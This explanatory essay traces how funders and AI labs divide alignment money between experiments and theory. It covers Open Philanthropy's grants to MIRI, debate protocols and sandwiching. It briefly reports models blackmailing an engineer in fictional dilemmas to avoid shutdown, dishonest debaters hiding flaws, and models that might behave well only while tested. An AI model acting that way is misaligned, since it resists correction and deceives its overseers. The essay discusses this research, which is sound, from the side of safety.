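# How funders and AI labs divide alignment money between experiments and theory

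## Experiments, theory and the speed of feedback

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also includes in its definition work on avoiding harmful side effects and keeping systems under human oversight. It warns that methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones. AI companies, charitable foundations and governments fund this research, which includes both experiments on existing models and mathematical and conceptual work on models that may not exist for years.

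*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, places most of the work on a spectrum. At one end, researchers experiment with current systems to learn what will work, which in practice means a lot of programming. At the other end, they reason about how future systems might behave. They typically look for a property that a safe learning algorithm should have, then try to design an algorithm that has it or a way to check for it, and they spend much of their time proving theorems. An empirical agenda, then, is a research programme whose main evidence comes from experiments on trained models, while a theoretical agenda is one whose main output is definitions, proofs or formal models, whether or not experiments follow.

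Either way, someone has an idea, tries it and finds out whether it worked. The speed of feedback is how long this cycle takes. With language models it can be extremely short. Ethan Perez's *Tips for empirical alignment research* (2024) repeats another researcher's advice to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible, and adds that a single message to a chatbot is sometimes enough. Slow cycles matter most to people who expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) soon. The founders of Resolution, a nonprofit for theory-heavy alignment research that started in 2026, argue in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that the field will get very few cycles if separate organisations share ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives in a few years.

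### One experiment and one proof

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had found that models from across the industry sometimes did drastic things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how they trained this behavior out of Claude. They first generated scenarios much like the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. When they ran the test again, the average misalignment rate over three such dilemmas had fallen only from 22% to 15%.

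So they changed the data. They had the model write its answers under extra instructions that drew out explicit reasoning about its values, then deleted the instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Then they tried conversations in which the user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these worked as well as 85 million of the earlier kind. Each change required a new dataset, a training run and a test, which takes days or weeks. The team used a simple form of training for most of these experiments so they could easily try many variants.

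The usefulness of fast feedback depends on what it measures. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios resembling the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits that the training had not imitated. A team that saw only the test score would have thought the problem nearly solved. Nobody can yet run the measurement on a far more capable model, which also limits what fast feedback can show.

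Debate, a training scheme that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is an example of theoretical work. Two AI systems argue about a question too hard for a human judge, narrowing the dispute until the judge can settle one small step. If they disagree about a large piece of software, the argument might come down to which version of a library is installed, and the judge would only have to check that. Using the mathematics of how much computation a problem requires, the three researchers proved that a limited judge could in principle reach correct answers on much harder problems this way.

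In 2020 Barnes described how, in experiments, a dishonest debater could break an easy question into sub-questions so difficult that the honest debater could not find the error, even if both knew there was one. A 2024 protocol avoided this problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in full, which gave up much of what made debate attractive. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offered a better solution. One AI, the prover, splits the claim into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, only gives each sub-claim a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and claim that it is too high or too low. If the flaw is too well hidden for either of them to find, the prover has nothing to point to and loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average without much more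 computation than its opponent.

The proof that an honest prover can win requires that the conclusion not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims. The protocol rejects true arguments that fail this condition, which makes it less useful but not less safe. An earlier preprint defined the condition with conditional instead of marginal probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem that the version dated July 2026 corrects. A proposed answer to Barnes's obstacle took five years, and the corrected version took about another year. The theorem still only describes what happens at the equilibrium of a game. It doesn't show that practical training would reach that equilibrium, and Resolution's founders think debate is useless if training does not.

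### Work that is both

Several groups have also tested debate experimentally, by running debates between language models, and found some signs that judges become more accurate. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) combines a theorem with an experiment. Its method does not assume that one of the debaters is honest. Instead, the checker saves a model's state and returns the model to it before each question, so that the model answers with no memory of the other questions. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, the checker consulted its judge about 76 times, while doing the largest computation directly would have taken about 67 million consultations. Debate and rewinding are both forms of scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people, with AI help, judge work too difficult for them to check alone.

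Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, is mostly experimental. But Timaeus, one of the groups that formed Resolution, starts from a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory and applies it to models with billions of parameters.

How much money goes to "theory" therefore depends on who classifies the work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists debate under "Make AI solve it" and asymptotic guarantees (proofs that a training method becomes safe as data and training time grow, given stated assumptions) under "Theory". A theorem about debate could go under either heading. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the same work may appear under several headings. The review's top-level division also changed, from "control" and "understanding" in 2024 to "black-box" and "white-box" in 2025, and neither version separates experiments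 from theory.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people can evaluate it. He puts experiments and formal proofs in the easier category, and conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking and arguing about it, in the harder one. His examples of conceptual research include the original debate proposal, even though it contains proofs. He also notes that some conceptual work becomes testable as models improve. A research programme can therefore change category even if its researchers' views stay the same.

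### Who pays, and in what form

Companies fund alignment work through salaries and computing power. They don't take applications or publish funding decisions, so outsiders have to infer a company's preferences from whom it employs and what those employees release. The 2025 review's guess is that more than 500 full-time staff, mostly paid by industry, work on adjusting models' behaviour step by step during and after training. Company funding probably favours experiments. 80,000 Hours finds fewer theory posts, with most of the supporting roles in universities, where pay is lower.

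Foundations mostly make grants. The largest foundation discussed here is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and has given out more than $4 billion across all its causes since 2014. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports an academic grant of $412,500 over two years for safer AI agents. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a much larger grant to Resolution, with a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

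Funders also issue requests for proposals, which are public calls for applications that list the research they want. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, had four relevant calls open in March 2026, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap* (2026). Calls are useful evidence about a funder because the funder commits to topics before anyone applies.

Governments fund both experiments and theory. UK AISI launched a funding programme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 and has since announced 60 grants and £27 million in total support, part of it from partners. ARIA, a British government research agency, focused more directly on theory. Its programme director, Nora Ammann, recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the original 2024 plan was to use advanced AI in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees.

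### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that one experimental attempt takes 1 month and has a 5% chance of a useful result, and that there is a 30% chance that such results still hold for far more capable AI. Suppose that one theoretical attempt takes 18 months, with chances of 30% and 80%. All these numbers are made up. If *n* is the number of complete attempts that fit into the time left, *p* the chance that one attempt succeeds and *h* the chance that the results still hold, then

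chance of a lasting result = *h* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)

With 36 months left, experimenters get 36 attempts and an 84% chance of at least one useful result. Multiplying by 30% gives about 25%. Theorists get two attempts and a 51% chance, which becomes about 41%. With 12 months left, experimenters still have about a 14% chance, and theorists have no chance because they can't finish even one attempt in that time.

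| Months left | Experiments, 1 month per try | Theory, 18 months per try | Theory, 6 months per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14% | 0% | 41% |
| 36 | 25% | 41% | 71% |

The last column shows what people hope for when they pay for AI tools to speed up theory. Working faster helps the experimenters much less here. Doubling their pace over 36 months would raise their chance of success from 25% to only 29%, because more attempts can't raise it above the 30% chance that the results carry over.

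That ceiling is the most debatable part of the model. It assumes that the experimental results either all carry over or all fail to. If each experimental result instead had an independent 30% chance of carrying over, and each theoretical result an independent 80% chance, both approaches would come out at 42% after 36 months and theory's advantage would disappear. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether experiments fail for a common reason.

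In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) do make one large shared bet, but they think it is a good one. They assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly when computing power and research effort grow gradually. If so, flaws should show up while there is still a chance to fix them, and methods need to work only for the next several steps up in scale. With the invented numbers, anyone who puts the 30% above about 48% should prefer experiments even with 36 months left. Shah and colleagues also question how much time is available. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030 and doubt that theoretical guarantees will be ready, so they concentrate on methods that fit easily into the way companies already train models.

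Others doubt that theory succeeds 30% of the time. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a 2022 comment that the vast majority of the technical work needed against an AI takeover is empirical, and that she was sceptical of most of the theoretical alignment research she had seen. *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) argues from history that most fields have got nowhere without a constant supply of new evidence. If theory's chance of success per attempt is below about 17%, experiments do better than theory at 36 months too.

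People who favour theory mostly dispute the 30% for carrying over. Resolution's founders call the companies' methods reactive and say that they work but give no principled idea of when they will stop working. But the founders expect to prove guarantees about neural networks only under assumptions about training that may not strictly hold, so theory's 80% is open to dispute too.

A funder can end up paying for both experiments and theory without settling any of this. A funder who thinks 12 months and 36 months are equally likely gets about 20% from either approach.

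### Five possible causes

A funder can make the same choice as in the example for reasons other than speed. These reasons are hard to separate from speed because an experiment on a current model is usually quick, relevant and easy to assess. But these qualities don't always occur together. Carlsmith points out that if ordinary training turned out to produce models that scheme against their developers, researchers might have to train models from scratch in many different ways, and the experiments would quickly become very expensive. Five possible reasons are worth checking against any particular decision.

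1. Speed of feedback. The funder wants results soon enough to correct the next step. If this is the real reason, the same funder should warm to theory when theory's loop gets shorter.
2. Relevance to current systems. The funder wants work that applies to the models companies are actually building. A slow proof about a real training method can qualify, and a quick experiment on a toy system may not.
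3. Ease of judging quality. The funder cannot tell good theory from bad. Checking a proof settles only part of this, since someone must still decide whether the definitions capture the right problem.
4. Supply of researchers. The funder would pay for more theory but cannot find people to do it. Resolution's founders say that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one of the things holding up alignment money now.
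5. Time left. The funder expects very capable AI soon. An 18-month loop is no great handicap with thirty years to go, so this cause and the speed of feedback tend to act together, but a funder can change its mind about the date while the loop stays exactly as long as it was.

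## 2013 to 2020: Open Philanthropy weighs MIRI's theoretical research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years its staff mostly wrote and spoke about what could go wrong when machines became smarter than people. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to mathematical research. By 2016 it was spending about $2 million a year, and Open Philanthropy was considering a grant that would have closed much of its funding gap.

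### Agent foundations

MIRI called its research programme agent foundations. The aim was a theory of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs, make decisions and reason about itself or about machines like it. Nobody expected to run the results as software. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, said that the researchers imagined having a computer the size of Jupiter on which to build a safe AI, and looked for problems that they still would not know how to solve.

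Logical uncertainty is one of these problems. For example, no foreseeable computer could work out the digit of π that sits 10^100 places after the decimal point, so a sensible person would say there is a 10% chance it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this answer. One of its rules is that if A logically implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. The axioms of arithmetic have probability 1, and they imply either that the digit is a 7 or that it isn't, so the probability has to be exactly 1 or 0. Anyone who follows all the rules must therefore already know every theorem. People and machines don't, so they need weaker rules.

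MIRI had two partial answers by early 2016. "Inductive Coherence" gave a way to respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of two claims that can't both be true add up to at most 1. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" gave a way to learn from patterns, so that after seeing enough digits of π the method would assign equal probability to a 5 and a 3 at some distant place. Soares admitted that neither paper was very compelling alone. MIRI was interested in the fact that the simple ways of respecting logical relationships and learning from patterns did not fit together.

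Later in 2016 MIRI's researchers found a method that did both, which they called logical induction. It treats a probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The prices must not let any reasonably fast betting program make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the price of "this digit is a 7" stayed at 20 cents for digit after digit. A program could keep selling those tickets and profit without limit, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. And if tickets on two incompatible claims cost more than $1 together, a program could sell both and be sure of a profit, so the prices have to be logically consistent too.

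None of this work was practical. One reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" complained that an algorithm that lists all possible proofs takes exponential time. Soares replied that even an impractically slow algorithm was progress, because earlier definitions of ideal reasoning could not run on any computer. The link to safety was also indirect. Soares expected any general AI to face questions it could not fully work out, such as what another program will do. A theory of how to handle such questions might let designers build systems whose reasoning they understood in principle. Soares doubted that people could make an AI's reasoning reliable any other way.

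### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy had found MIRI's work hard to assess, so its staff set up a long review. MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy asked it to favour work by newer staff, because the reviewers wanted to know whether MIRI's next hire was likely to produce anything valuable. This also kept out older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of the funder's four technical advisers. Four of the five results were about logical uncertainty, and one was about software that reasons about its own proofs.

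The other advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Olah and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. Two advisers reviewed each of MIRI's four written results, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up logical induction and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, heard it in person, but no outside reviewer saw it. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and at the end the staff and advisers met for a whole day.

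Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might fund, though it called the second conclusion particularly tentative. Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers thought that the five results together were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and that a supervised student would have been much more productive. They also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data.

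One paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did impress reviewers. They had worked with HOL, a system that checks mathematical proofs by computer, and found a way for it to reason about its own proofs through many levels. A program might need this if it wanted to install a new version of itself and first prove that the new version was safe. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside expert estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. One of the funder's advisers thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it less promising than usual as safety research. This adviser expected future AI to reason by rules of thumb and only occasionally by proving theorems. The other adviser who reviewed the paper thought it about as promising as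 most safety proposals, but expected that people would have to train AI systems to reason well and find out by experience whether they were reliable.

The reviewers were able to judge this theory and mostly admired it, but it did not persuade them. Their objection, at least to this paper, was about its relevance.

For the rest, it is harder to tell. MIRI had predicted before the review that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If MIRI was right, a bad review was almost no evidence about its progress. Open Philanthropy reported the prediction and answered that it could see no better method, apart from the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

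In reply, Soares agreed that, by default, people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human AI systems reasoned. But Soares disagreed with the advisers about how hard it would be to align such systems without that understanding. Soares also thought basic research could change which type of advanced AI came first more easily than the advisers believed. On rules of thumb, Soares argued that they approximate something, and if that thing doesn't work, the approximation probably won't work well either.

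Soares also said the work was so hard to judge because deciding which odd gaps in a theory are worth pursuing takes mathematical intuition, which is hard to pass on. Soares thought judging it should get easier as MIRI built up a record of solving its chosen problems or failing to. That is reasonable, but a funder would have to pay for several years before being able to use that record.

### A small grant despite the doubts

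Without these reservations, Open Philanthropy would have recommended about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It recommended $500,000 for one year. The staff thought they could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and they chose the one they felt would best signal their attitude. The grant was similar in size to what they expected to give good academic groups, although they did not think MIRI's research alone was worth as much as those groups' research.

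Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI a grant, partly because its staff thought their doubts might be wrong. MIRI had worked on these problems for years while almost nobody else did, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about them longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. The staff also thought that MIRI drew capable people into the field, and they credited it with writing in depth about AI alignment as early as 2001. In May 2016 MIRI had announced a second agenda closer to machine learning, which the staff hoped to like better. MIRI's senior people had also given the review a lot of their time, and some payment for that seemed fair.

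Open Philanthropy said that a longer time frame was best for settling its most important questions, and that it would probably renew MIRI's grant after a year and reassess more deeply after two. To continue its support after that, it would want a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case that the theory was relevant, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some new benefit. The staff also worried that MIRI had very little hands-on experience with machine learning, since they suspected that safety research works best when it stays close to the most advanced systems.

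### Dewey's 20% and 10%

Open Philanthropy had promised to explain its view of the theory itself, and Dewey did so the next year. Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017) is about the core of agent foundations, the attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. After more than 100 hours of trying to write down a detailed case for it, Dewey fell back on a simple one:

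1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems nobody will be able to intervene once they are capable enough.
2. If its designers have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide, they will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make the AI pursue the wrong goals, with catastrophic results.
4. So the designers should start by working out such an account.

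Dewey agreed with much of this, including that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He doubted whether MIRI's research would supply a satisfactory account in a usable form.

Dewey put the chance that MIRI's approach would apply to advanced AI at perhaps 25%. AIXI, a complete mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, already existed, but Dewey could find no case in which anyone had used it, or anything like it, to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. Dewey thought that if advanced systems turned out to be similar to current ones, and MIRI's approach was going to work on them, some early version ought to work on current systems. Attempts to show this, Dewey said, would be the most likely way to change the estimate. Much of the 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look nothing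 like the AI of 2017, and Dewey did not know how to get much evidence about that case.

MIRI's theoretical work on reliability also had few strong supporters among AI researchers. Dewey thought that good basic science would have attracted more, even if it looked strange, and noted that other ideas from MIRI had done so. This is the weakest part of the argument, because philosophers had also mostly ignored MIRI's work on decision theory, which Dewey was fairly sure was a major step forward in philosophy. But a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory seriously admired it, and the reliability work had no equivalent supporters.

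Because of these two doubts, Dewey thought there was about a 20% chance that the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if MIRI fully developed it and others did relatively little alignment research.

Other people would also do alignment research. Dewey favoured training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and thought it about 75% likely that this sort of research was more promising than MIRI's. The idea owed much to Christiano. The approach suited the AI of the time, and it did not need a perfect model of human values, since even a crude one would include the fact that people don't want an AI to kill them. Dewey also expected that if a lack of basic theory was dangerous, some of the resulting failures would appear early, in weaker systems, and that researchers who cared about alignment would recognise them and go back to the theory. Dewey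 admitted that some failures might appear only in very capable systems.

Dewey lowered the credence from 20% to about 10% after taking other research into account, and treated the lower figure as the one that mattered for decisions. He estimated it without a formula. The drop means he thought other work would make MIRI's theory unnecessary in about half of the cases where it would have helped by itself.

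A 10% chance of significantly helping with a problem this serious is not small, and Dewey did not think the work should stop. Other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it, so Open Philanthropy's support could make a real difference if the theory turned out to matter. MIRI could also use more money immediately, whereas most safety research needed a lot of staff time as well. However, Dewey expected most of the value of current grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and AI risk, and MIRI's theory did little for that. Dewey concluded that MIRI was about the right size to keep testing the idea and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

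### The replies

Soares called this a decent summary and changed the third step. He had in mind small, early mistakes like one in the C programming language. In the early 1970s its designers decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that decision still causes security holes. Soares thought a serious flaw was less likely to end in catastrophe than to leave developers with an AI that did not work, or one they could see was misaligned but could not fix in any reasonable time. On this account, the theory is valuable because it is hard to improvise late in a project, which is also a reply to Dewey's hope that researchers could return to it after the first warnings.

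Soares thought AIXI was also a poor test because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. Shannon's work on information and Turing's on computation were better examples of what basic theory could do.

Others in the discussion under Dewey's post attacked the comparison with Christiano's approach. One commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked more promising only because far fewer people had tried to find flaws in it. Christiano accepted the basic point, but answered that a concrete proposal is much easier to criticise usefully, and that his had reached the stage of writing code. The same commenter pointed out that all four technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or now favoured approaches based on it, and that two of them worked at OpenAI. Another participant replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who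 had started out on MIRI's approach and then moved away from it. Even so, a panel with a theorist or two from outside machine learning would have made the funder's judgement of relevance more convincing, because people with a machine learning background might underrate the relevance of MIRI's work.

Another reader argued that even at Dewey's 10%, as many people as were available should work on the theory. Dewey would presumably answer that the same money did more elsewhere, an answer that would depend mostly on the argument about building up the field.

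Only one exchange dealt directly with feedback loops. A commenter objected that MIRI's programme had no way of learning from experiment, and promised to pay more attention when a theory paper named an experiment that could disprove it. Dewey thought that empirical feedback was hard to get on some problems but that MIRI could get more of it. His example was AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human Go players. The rules of Go determine who wins from any position if both sides play perfectly, but working out the winner takes far too long, so AlphaGo has to estimate. This estimating is a case of logical uncertainty in a working system, and Dewey wondered whether MIRI's theory could show how such systems fail. If it could, agent foundations would have had a much shorter feedback loop and a better claim to relevance.

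### Larger grants

Dewey's post was online by early July 2017. That October, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. That was two and a half times the earlier rate and not far below the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had turned down in 2016.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for making a large grant to MIRI. First, it had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the field generally regarded as outstanding. It had not previously found anyone of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's research. Second, it had made several more AI safety grants since 2016, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. It added that, on balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical. It said the review had only strengthened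 the case that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, given how different that research was from other work.

No outside reviewer had seen MIRI's logical induction result in 2016. It took about a year for MIRI to publish it, for a suitable expert to study it and for Open Philanthropy to make the grant. In that year Open Philanthropy learned that a strong outsider thought the mathematics was good. It did not learn that the theory applied to neural networks, and did not claim to. One anonymous opinion is thin support for a grant of this size, and Open Philanthropy said it would not generally make such a grant to another group on that basis alone. The other reasons were MIRI's long history in the field and its distinctive views.

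After that the grants kept growing and the explanations got shorter. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. The staff saw the pros and cons much as before, and the amount was based on the combined judgements of an internal committee for effective altruism support. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.) The 2020 grant was almost three times as large, and Open Philanthropy explained it in nearly the same words.

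| Award | Amount | Period | Average per year | Stated basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.5 million | Signal of mixed feelings after the review |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25 million | Expert praise for logical induction; less worry about signalling |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33 million | Committee's combined judgements |
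| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3.85 million | Committee's combined judgements |

These four grants come to $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 for a project to retrain people for AI safety work.

MIRI (2020) announced the last of the four as its largest grant to date. Including about $1.06 million still to come from the 2019 award, MIRI expected $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy, roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. That implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year, compared with $2 million in 2016. Good Ventures, the foundation that is Open Philanthropy's main source of money, lists its share of the grant as $6,243,750 in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020). The other $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later dropped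 its partnership with Delo, and other funders made up the difference.

The 2019 and 2020 grants were for general support, and MIRI had started new research directions in 2017, so the money also paid for work outside agent foundations. The grants therefore don't show growing confidence in agent foundations. The committee's scores might have reflected confidence in the people at MIRI or in the new research, or a larger total budget. Open Philanthropy did not say which.

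### How much speed counted

The best explanation for the small 2016 grant is that the advisers doubted the theory would help with the AI they expected, and even the paper they admired did not change that. The difficulty of judging the research comes second. It best explains the 2017 increase, because a credible expert's opinion led Open Philanthropy to give more.

Speed affected the assessment of MIRI's research in three ways. The reviewers counted the pace of progress against MIRI when they compared its output with a graduate student's. Their 20-year condition combined a date with a guess about method, which makes it hard to separate time left from relevance. Dewey preferred having AI systems learn from people partly because he expected failures of that approach to show up early enough to correct, which is an argument about feedback. Speed was therefore a stronger argument for learning from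 people than against MIRI's theory.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI more money, though, and lengthened the grant from one year to three, while MIRI's feedback loop stayed just as long. This suggests that speed was not decisive. A shortage of researchers did not hold the grants back either. MIRI could have hired more people with more money in 2016, and Open Philanthropy counted MIRI's ability to attract people in its favour.

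### Later judgements

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has since made a harsher charge and invited readers to refute it. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* sets out the belief that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around it had bad estimates of when advanced AI would come and how likely it was to end in disaster, and that these estimates controlled funding. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that MIRI's theory deserved more money in 2016. A higher risk of disaster would make every approach to alignment more valuable. But earlier dates would have made agent foundations look worse by the advisers' own standard, because they thought it least likely to help if deep learning led to advanced AI soon.

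The advisers' views on method have held up well. In *What just happened?* (2026), part of a critical history of the field, Richard Ngo says that events have vindicated Christiano's expectation that developers could approach human-level AI with existing methods, without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. That outcome also counts against one of Soares's two points from 2016, the hope that basic research could change which type of AI came first. Soares's other point, about how hard it is to align such systems without understanding them, is still in dispute.

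Yet Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, now favours agent foundations. Ngo argues that both MIRI and Christiano treated an understanding of intelligence as useful mainly for building a safe AI from scratch. They therefore overlooked a third possibility, that developers might build a powerful neural network without understanding intelligence and researchers might then use a theory of intelligence to align it. For this to work, the theory has to apply to neural networks. Dewey gave only about a 25% chance that it would apply to advanced AI, and much of that 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the machine learning of 2017.

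## 2017 to 2022: Funders turn to work on deep learning systems

While Open Philanthropy was increasing its grants to MIRI, researchers were building working versions of the approach Dewey preferred, in which AI systems learn from people. At OpenAI, Christiano ran the language model alignment team and led the research for a paper on learning from human preferences, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. In this method, people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly.

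In 2020 Christiano led a project that used the method to teach a language model to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. The model's summaries were better than the ones the posters had written. When the team pushed the training too hard, the summaries became repetitive and offensive, so it added a penalty for straying too far from human examples. Cotra observed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) that until about 2019 researchers had no model that could outdo people at an open-ended task like this, and that they had formed most of their alignment agendas before then.

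### Cotra's argument

Cotra published the essay in March 2021, speaking for herself. Open Philanthropy had not decided whether to make such work a priority and was not taking applications for it.

Cotra argued that people will eventually have to supervise, or find good reasons to trust, models more capable than almost everyone at almost everything. Nobody had such a model to practise on, but she thought that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, already posed a small version of the problem. Its training data included a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. Yet if someone described an illness to it, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. Cotra called models like this narrowly superhuman, meaning that they had the potential to outdo some group of people at some task.

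Her next premise is that drawing out this ability is a small version of the later problem. A Go program can train itself to a superhuman level because the rules determine who won, so nobody needs to judge its moves. No rules determine which health advice is best, so the training signal has to come from people, who may know less than the model does. Solving this version would mean getting GPT-3's best advice and being able to tell that it was the best.

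Cotra then noted that engineers usually make progress by building prototypes and improving them. If many researchers practised on real models, they would be more likely to first meet dangerous behaviour in a model too weak to do catastrophic damage, while they still had time to study it. They would also learn practical skills, such as choosing and training human judges, and everyone would have more helpful AI assistants when the dangerous period came. She was not sure that any single method could work at every level of capability, but if one could, she expected this research to find it sooner.

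### The proposed experiments

Cotra wanted researchers to "sandwich" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. For example, expert software engineers could first train a model to write short computer programs, using demonstrations and feedback. Researchers would then start over and try to reach the same standard with people who cannot program. They could give these novices AI tools that explain technical terms, split each judgement among many people, or train the model to explain its program in simpler language. Cotra agreed with a reader that the experts' data must not be used at all in the novices' round. She also suggested that laypeople could oversee answers about economics or physics, and that people who know only one language could oversee translation.

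Normally nobody can tell whether novices have supervised a more knowledgeable system well. In a sandwiching experiment, researchers can find out by checking the novices' model against the experts' model, then change one thing and try again.

Cotra added conditions to distinguish the work from ordinary product development. Researchers should start from an existing model with well over a billion parameters and not make it bigger. The task should need human feedback, and the finished model should be useful, because she suspected that a worthless task would not pose much of an alignment problem.

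### Why she preferred this to theory

Cotra compared her proposal with conceptual research, citing MIRI and Christiano as her main examples. She guessed that funders and other researchers would find it easier to tell whether a paper on existing models was progress. Junior researchers would then get better mentoring, and the results would impress machine learning researchers who did not already care about long-term risk. She thought conceptual research was often foggy and hard to advance without a particular kind of taste.

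She described a team in which one lead researcher would supply the judgement and several engineers would do the day-to-day work, with reasonably good feedback loops. A strong software engineer could retrain for this work in 6 to 12 months. She said that maybe the most important advantage was room for growth. As companies trained more and larger models, work on aligning them could take up a constant share of all machine learning activity, perhaps 1% or 5%.

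Speed was part of the case, but Cotra gave more space to how easily others could judge the work and how many people could do it. For a funder with a lot of money and few proven theorists, the number of available people might be decisive even if theory moved just as fast.

### Objections

The most serious objection was about deception: a sufficiently capable model might behave well during training because it knew that people were testing it, then act against them later. Getting GPT-3 to give better health advice would not obviously help with that. Cotra accepted this weakness and was very unsure how relevant the work would be. She replied that only some conceptual research tackled the problem directly, and that it showed no clear sign of success yet. She also argued that small acts of treachery would probably come before large ones, so researchers working with real models could study the small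 ones.

Another worry was that companies would do this work anyway. Cotra thought they would choose easy tasks, hire the best human judges they could and rely on tricks that suit one product, whereas sandwiching deliberately makes the job harder than a business needs. As evidence, she cited Christiano's summarisation project, guessing that without him nobody would have produced a comparable paper for another year or so. There was also a fear that impressive demonstrations would draw more money into AI. Cotra replied that the industry was spending about 100 times as much on AI as was being spent on this kind of alignment research, so each extra dollar for the research would have to attract about $100 to AI to speed up both by the same proportion. She still counted the risk as a reason for some caution.

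Some people asked why researchers should not test Christiano's theoretical proposals. Cotra answered that few people understood the proposals well enough to design good tests, that funders and reviewers could not tell whether a test had helped, and that the proposals might change a lot within a year or two.

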